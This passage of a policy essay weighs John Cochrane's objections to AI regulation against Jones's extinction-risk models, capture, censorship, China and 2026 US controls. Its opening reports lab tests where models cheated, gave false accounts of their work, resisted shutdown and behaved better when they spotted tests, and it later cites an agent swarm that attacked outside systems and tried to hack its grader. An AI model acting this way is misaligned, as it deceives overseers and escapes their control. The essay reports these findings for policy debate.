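Evidence from 2025 and 2026 partly supports each view. In laboratory tests, leading models have sometimes cheated on tasks, given false accounts of what they had done and interfered with attempts to shut them down. Experimenters designed many of these situations to provoke bad behaviour, and the tests harmed nobody. So the milder machines Brooks expected have arrived. But models have also become better at recognising tests, and some behave better when they do. Developers have relied heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but this check is weakening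 because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning.

One could argue that these results already provide the concrete understanding that Cochrane, in his essay, requires before regulation, at least for rules about testing and reporting. He did not discuss these results with Bourne in 2026. But a sceptic could say that how a model behaves in an invented scenario is a poor guide to how it would behave in an office, much as early crash statistics were a poor guide to the jet age.

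### Growth against extinction

If no clear warning comes, somebody must weigh the benefits of going ahead against a risk nobody can measure. Jones (2023) sets out this trade-off in a simple model in *The A.I. Dilemma*. AI makes consumption grow at a rate g but carries an extinction risk δ each year. After T years of using AI, consumption per person has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Society chooses T to maximise that chance multiplied by u(c), the wellbeing people get from consumption c, with death counted as zero.

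The best choice is to keep using AI until u(c)/(u′(c)c) = g/δ. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today, because standard figures value a year of life at about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 per person. The right side is the growth gained for each unit of risk. If growth is 10% a year and the risk is 1% a year, the right side equals 10, so society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption.

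How long that takes depends on how quickly life gains value as people get richer. With log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, however rich people already are. Wellbeing and the value of a year of life both equal 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. That value reaches 10 when consumption has multiplied by e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. The chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. For comparison, American output per person only doubled over the past 40 years, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

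Economists often assume stronger risk aversion than this. With a coefficient of 2, compared with 1 for log utility, wellbeing in the model is 7 − 1/c. It is still 6 today but can never exceed 7, however high consumption rises. The value of a year of life is now 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%, so society stops after four and a half years.

| | Log utility | Risk aversion of 2 |
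|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing today | 6 | 6 |
| Wellbeing at 55 times today's consumption | 10 | 6.98 |
| The same, multiplied by a 67% chance of survival | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| Best time to stop | 40 years | 4.5 years |
| Extinction risk accepted by then | 33% | 4% |

A person with log utility takes the 40-year gamble because it gives an expected utility of 6.7, compared with 6 without it. The more cautious person refuses it, and would turn down even infinite wealth if the chance of extinction were above one in seven. Poorer people gain more from extra consumption, so in the model they accept more risk than richer people.

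Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up". If the annual risk is 2%, g/δ falls to 5, which is already below 6, so society should stop at once under either assumption. Nobody can measure the difference between 1% and 2%, but it changes the answer from 40 years to none. Such models still undermine the idea that a large enough boom would justify going ahead whatever the danger, though Cochrane could take this sensitivity as proof that they cannot guide policy.

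Cochrane has a stronger argument than growth, which he made in passing in August 2023. He said that anything that can cause so much damage is "also gonna be able to cure cancer" and dramatically lengthen human life. Jones also finds that longer life can justify more risk than growth can, because its value doesn't fall as quickly as that of extra consumption when people get richer. A summary from Markus' Academy, a Princeton lecture series, describes a more elaborate version of the model, in which a planner who simply adds up everyone's wellbeing treats a 10% chance of everyone dying like the certain death of 10% of people. If AI greatly reduced ordinary deaths, even large extinction risks could then be worth taking. This supports Cochrane's argument only if the cures require the dangerous systems. If safer AI could find the same cures ten years later, the benefit of hurrying would be limited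 to the lives saved during those ten years.

The simple model also leaves out learning, which is Cochrane's main subject. In a later paper, Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who show that delaying the adoption of a technology can be best when its harms are irreversible. A society that delays can still adopt the technology later, when it knows more.

### Paying for safety in advance

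The later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), assumes that AI will go ahead and estimates what safety is worth. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than the country's annual output per head. In Jones's baseline case, the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of that avoidable part. Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, or 8.3% if the risk is half as large. Neither calculation includes the welfare of future generations.

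Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0% and 2% and varying the other assumptions. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile in 65% of them. In the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026) in an article for Stanford's business school. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or the spending did too little to reduce it.

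Cochrane could arrive at zero in either way. By Jones's approximate formula, spending in the baseline case is worthwhile only if the risk over the decade is above about a third of 1%. The superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% by 2100 comes to about 0.05% a decade if spread evenly, which would justify no spending. An estimate anywhere near Irving's would justify enormous spending.

Cochrane could also doubt that spending money protects against a danger nobody understands. If spending were only a fifth as effective as Jones assumes, the best amount to spend would again be zero. But people can find out how effective safety research is by funding some of it, and Cochrane's trust in experience gives him a reason to support doing so.

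On the podcast, Cochrane complained that nobody had identified the market failure that would justify regulating AI. Jones names one, the "huge externalities" of the laboratories' work. A company keeps the profits from a more powerful model, but nearly all the people the model might kill are neither the company's owners nor its customers, so the company has too little reason to pay for safety. As one remedy, Jones has suggested taxing the chips that run AI and spending the revenue on safety research. The tax would not require companies to get a regulator's permission before releasing a model.

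## Who would impose a pause, and what it would do

Even a tax on chips needs somebody to set it, and Cochrane's most persistent objection is to the people who would be in charge. When others say that "we" should stop AI, he asks who they mean. In August 2023 he interrupted Li with "Who's this we, boss?" In the Hoover Institution broadcast that April, he had answered that "we" would be the same American government that runs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Centers for Disease Control and the Federal Reserve, and he doubted that it could pause AI "in just the right way".

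He put the same question to Acemoglu in the conclusion of the Just Relax essay. Acemoglu had written that disruption has unforeseen consequences, so "we" should not leave entrepreneurs to safeguard society's institutions. Cochrane agreed about the consequences but thought officials could not foresee them either. Eugene Volokh, the free-speech scholar who founded The Volokh Conspiracy, recommended the essay there but called himself "somewhat more worried" than Cochrane, without saying about what.

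Some of the 2023 appeals answered Cochrane's question of who would impose a pause. The extinction statement did not say who should act, but the pause letter called on laboratories to act first and on governments to step in if they failed. Yudkowsky wanted states to take a list of measures that went as far as bombing rogue data centres, though few people would trust any government with that list.

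Cochrane's alternative also leaves people in charge, since it relies on competing companies under ordinary law. That works well when a bad decision hurts mainly the company that made it and its customers. But if a system could kill everyone, the most optimistic developer decides for all the others. Suppose such a system is lethal, and five laboratories each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead. Nick Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse. A single regulator with the same error rate would make that mistake 10% of the time, but could also block a safe system that all five laboratories wanted to build.

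One commenter on *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI* favoured an international pause because they expected governments to regulate AI badly. The commenter argued that a pause requires less technical competence. Officials enforcing a ban on large training runs would not have to work out which models are safe, but they would need far more power over other countries than an ordinary regulator has.

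### The market-failure test

On the Cato Institute podcast, Cochrane described how economists should judge a proposed rule. Its supporters should first document a market failure, a case where voluntary trade gives a bad result, as when a factory saves money by polluting its neighbours' air. They should then show that the rule would fix the failure, and consider how the government might fail too.

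The failure Jones identifies, that laboratories do not pay for the danger they impose on outsiders, could be enormous. He values a 1% risk of death at $100,000 a person. At that rate, a company that imposed this risk on 340 million Americans would owe them $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. No company could pay that, and no court could collect damages after an extinction. Even at a risk of one in 10,000, the company would owe $340 billion.

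Competition adds to the problem. Suppose that two companies each earn $10 billion if they develop AI at the same speed, but if only one speeds up, it earns $18 billion and its rival earns $2 billion. Whatever its rival does, each company earns $8 billion more by speeding up, so both do it. Each then earns the same $10 billion as if both had gone slowly, and everyone lives with the extra risk.

In *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, Howell (2026) wants AI leaders to look for solutions themselves instead of passing the problem to politicians. But American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

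Cochrane might well call such an agreement a cartel. Economists usually object to cartels for restricting output, but that objection is weaker when the output harms outsiders. James Buchanan, a founder of public choice economics whom Cochrane cites in the essay, made a similar point in 1969 when he argued that a polluting monopolist already produces less than competing firms would, so a tax to cut its pollution could make matters worse.

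Cochrane could still object that a multiplication is not the documented failure he asked for. Amodei cites something closer to one, the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was injured and the damage was small. The attacks did harm outsiders, but hacking is already illegal, and such a minor failure doesn't establish that a more capable swarm could kill everyone.

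Still, the possible loss is so large that even a small risk would be a market failure. Cochrane's case is stronger on the remaining steps, where he predicts that governments would censor, large companies would shape the rules in their favor, and China would keep developing AI anyway.

### Censorship

Cochrane thinks regulators would use their power over chatbots to control what people say, because chatbots are a means of communication. He compares today's worries about misinformation to those the Catholic Church might have had about the printing press. He told Bourne that if companies had to submit models for approval, the first thing a regulator would type is "tell me who really won the 2020 election" or a question about Tiananmen Square.

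China's rules support his argument. Since August 2023 they have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and chatbots that could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment. American governments have also shown some interest in controlling what AI produces. Sooran mentions a satirist who fought California over an AI-made video of a presidential candidate, and in October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of the state law involved in that dispute. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality.

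Cochrane's American example is less settled than he suggests. He writes that *Murthy v. Missouri* revealed how the government had used threats of regulation to censor Facebook and X. The Supreme Court had ruled three months before his essay that the plaintiffs lacked standing, and it did not decide whether officials had broken the law.

However, most of the proposals about extinction do not concern opinions. An inspector enforcing a cap on computing power counts chips and has no reason to ask a model about an election. Tests for dangerous capabilities come closer to regulating speech, since instructions for making a pathogen are text, but a tester can check for them without asking about politics.

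The harder problem is that an official who can delay a product worth billions can ask for favours that appear in no rule, and a company may grant them to get its approval. This danger is greatest under licensing, where officials judge models one by one. A pause that applies to every system above a published size gives them much less to bargain with. Cochrane treated licensing and a pause alike in August 2023, when he said that a pause on language models leads to censorship, but his argument is much stronger against licensing.

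### Capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to benefit the firms it is meant to restrain. The economist George Stigler, whom Cochrane also cites, argued in 1971 that industries seek regulation mainly to keep out competitors. In the United States, for example, the Civil Aeronautics Board did not admit a single new trunk airline, or big national carrier, from 1938 to 1978. Congress then phased out the board's control of fares and routes, and flying became cheaper. But Congress kept the separate agency that certifies aircraft as safe, so the deregulation that Cochrane praises left safety regulation in place.

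He expects AI companies to behave as the airlines did. He told Bourne that a company that has just put $100 billion into a model has a product with "a half-life of about six months" and no profits, so it wants to stop anyone else from building on its idea. Rules also cost a small firm proportionally more, because a safety report takes about the same work whatever the company's size. In the essay he accused big technology companies of using safety fears to crush start-ups and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and alter.

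The best test of this is the plan Amodei (2026) published in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants legislation to require risk assessments, testing, auditing, and evaluators who work inside the laboratories. The legislation would also set the pace of development and limit how fast AI could be used to build better AI. A much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it could help build its successor. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

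Anthropic has something to gain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that it is ahead of its competitors, has had two profitable quarters in a row and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would let developers work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which a public choice economist would read as a plain statement of self-interest.

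The details suit Anthropic less well. An equal waiting period would preserve the leader's head start, but it would also stop the leader from using its best model to pull further ahead. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this wait to itself. Anthropic gives something up by waiting, though two weeks is a small sacrifice for looking responsible.

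Karpf shares the suspicion of the companies that leads Cochrane to want fewer rules, but he doesn't take Anthropic's interest as a reason for governments to stay out. He thinks the industry cannot be trusted to police itself and that regulation shapes which uses of a technology are profitable, so he wants rules that the companies do not write.

Some people calling for limits have no stake in an AI company. Yudkowsky and Soares want to shut down the frontier companies' main business, which would destroy the investments that Cochrane thinks regulation protects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei merely asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Capture cannot explain why these people want limits, but it may explain which limits they get. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists supported bans on Sunday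 liquor sales out of conviction, while bootleggers profited because the bans closed their legal competitors. Sincere support for a law is therefore not evidence that the law will do what its supporters want.

### China

Cochrane said in April 2023 that "China is not gonna stop developing AI." In July 2026 he told Bourne that Americans could slow the technology at home but not in China, and he was glad they couldn't slow it there. He called competition between countries one of the best protections against governments that would switch off a technology to preserve old ways of doing things. Safety researchers fear the same competition because anyone who slows down to be careful risks falling behind, and that risk will discourage a sensible pause as much as a foolish one.

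His objection would apply to a pause in America alone, but the pause letter called for one that included every key developer, and Yudkowsky wanted a worldwide halt. Either would depend on whether anyone could get China to agree and then check that it complied. McMaster, a former national security adviser, thought the Chinese would probably not accept American ethical standards, though he suggested that the Communist Party might fear language models. Ferguson argued that outsiders had already constrained Chinese experiments in human genetics, and that the United States should set standards while it was ahead.

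The history of arms control suggests that inspection matters more than signatures. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which provided for no inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors watch the other side destroy its missiles, and the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 by 1991. Even that treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of breaking it.

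AI would be easier to inspect than germs in one respect because, as Li pointed out in the August 2023 Hoover Institution broadcast, it is built on chips. The most advanced chips come from a few factories, and the largest data centres are hard to hide. But a laboratory that finds a more efficient method can train the same model with fewer chips, so a fixed cap would gradually stop working. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its chip export controls, and he warns that compliance will be hard to verify.

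The US and China have set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. After Trump met President Xi in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

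This is close to what Cochrane predicted in 2023, when he thought a conference could agree not to let AI pull the trigger. But it is far from a pause, because neither government has announced a limit on training, and inspectors cannot check an unwritten promise about weapons.

### The July 2026 statement

In July 2026, Cochrane disagreed with his fellow economists mainly about jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the "We Must Act Now" statement, according to SiliconANGLE's *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026). The statement is a few sentences long. It warns that AI may transform the economy and names one risk, "large-scale job displacement". It urges economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand the change and to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits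 society". It does not mention extinction or a pause.

Cochrane found it absurd to propose steering AI while admitting ignorance of what it will do. He also thought economists hardly needed urging to study AI, since many papers on it were already appearing. On jobs, he pointed to the British textile industry of the early 1800s. Automated looms lowered skilled weavers' wages, but cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it and employment in the industry grew.

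Other economists shared some of his doubts. Henderson agreed with the statement's forecasts but thought "steer" sounded like government control. Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, refused to sign because the statement was so vague that his name might later lend support to policies he had not seen. He also thought steering AI was a bad idea because inventors cannot know whether their inventions will replace workers or help them. He suspected the word "steer" came from Acemoglu, who had helped revise the text and has long argued for redirecting technology. Acemoglu told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade. But in a *Wall Street Journal* survey a month before the statement, quoted by beSpacific (2026) in *We Must Act Now – Warning on AI*, half of 16 leading economists expected no net change in jobs.

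Smith nevertheless called AI "a very severe security threat" that does require action. His position is consistent, because a government that cannot predict how AI will affect employment might still be able to stop a company from releasing a tool for making pathogens. Cochrane's reply to the statement therefore does little to answer the argument about extinction.

### Approval before release

On the podcast, Bourne raised a related proposal, saying that at least two signatories wanted companies to convince a regulator that a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models, was safe before releasing it. The FDA requires this for drugs. Cochrane said that such a "preemptive permissions regime" frightened him, mainly because of censorship. In 2023 he had also predicted that officials would take 10 to 15 years to certify each invention.

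Economists have long criticised the FDA on similar grounds. An official who approves a harmful drug may face a scandal, but nobody blames the official for patients who die waiting for a good one. In 1973 Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen from more than 40 to about 16 after Congress tightened the rules in 1962, and he attributed most of the fall to the new law.

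But drug approval has also prevented a disaster that nobody had foreseen. Congress began requiring proof of safety in 1938, after a liquid medicine killed about 100 people. In 1960 the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey used that law to hold up thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, because she found the evidence of its safety inadequate. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, very few of them American. Kelsey did not need to predict the birth defects, because the law put the burden of proof on the manufacturer.

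That burden is harder to meet for AI. A drug company can run a trial on a few thousand patients, but an AI company has no comparable way to test for extinction risk, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Approval before release would also come too late if the danger arose while the company was still using the model internally. Amodei's speed limit and a cap on training both address that stage, but a regulator modelled on the FDA might not.

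### The controls of 2026

When Cochrane spoke to Bourne, the United States already had something like the regime he feared. In June 2026 an executive order set out a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) described the practice as licensing in all but name. Cochrane discussed California governor Gavin Newsom's order on AI and jobs at some length, but said only that Trump's AI order was "probably worth reading too".

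In this case, the "we" he asked about was federal officials, who used a law written to control exports and acted under an unpublished framework. In November The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), that the administration would not disclose how the framework worked. Outsiders had little way to know whether officials had asked about pathogens or about the 2020 election. This secrecy is a problem even for people who think the models were dangerous, because outsiders cannot judge whether withdrawing them made anyone safer.

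The episode went against his predictions in other ways. The government acted at once, and the models were back within 19 days, not 10 to 15 years. The government's strongest measure applied to a leading company instead of protecting it from newcomers.

A secret and improvised system is poor evidence about one with published tests, deadlines and a right of appeal. Cochrane's work on banking suggests that he might object least to a published cap on computing power. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Cochrane has little faith in those supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had noticed weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023 but had not made it fix them fast enough. Cochrane prefers his own simple rule about how banks raise money, which depends less on what supervisors notice, and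 a cap would be a similar kind of rule. He could fairly answer that people had seen hundreds of bank runs before he proposed his banking rule.
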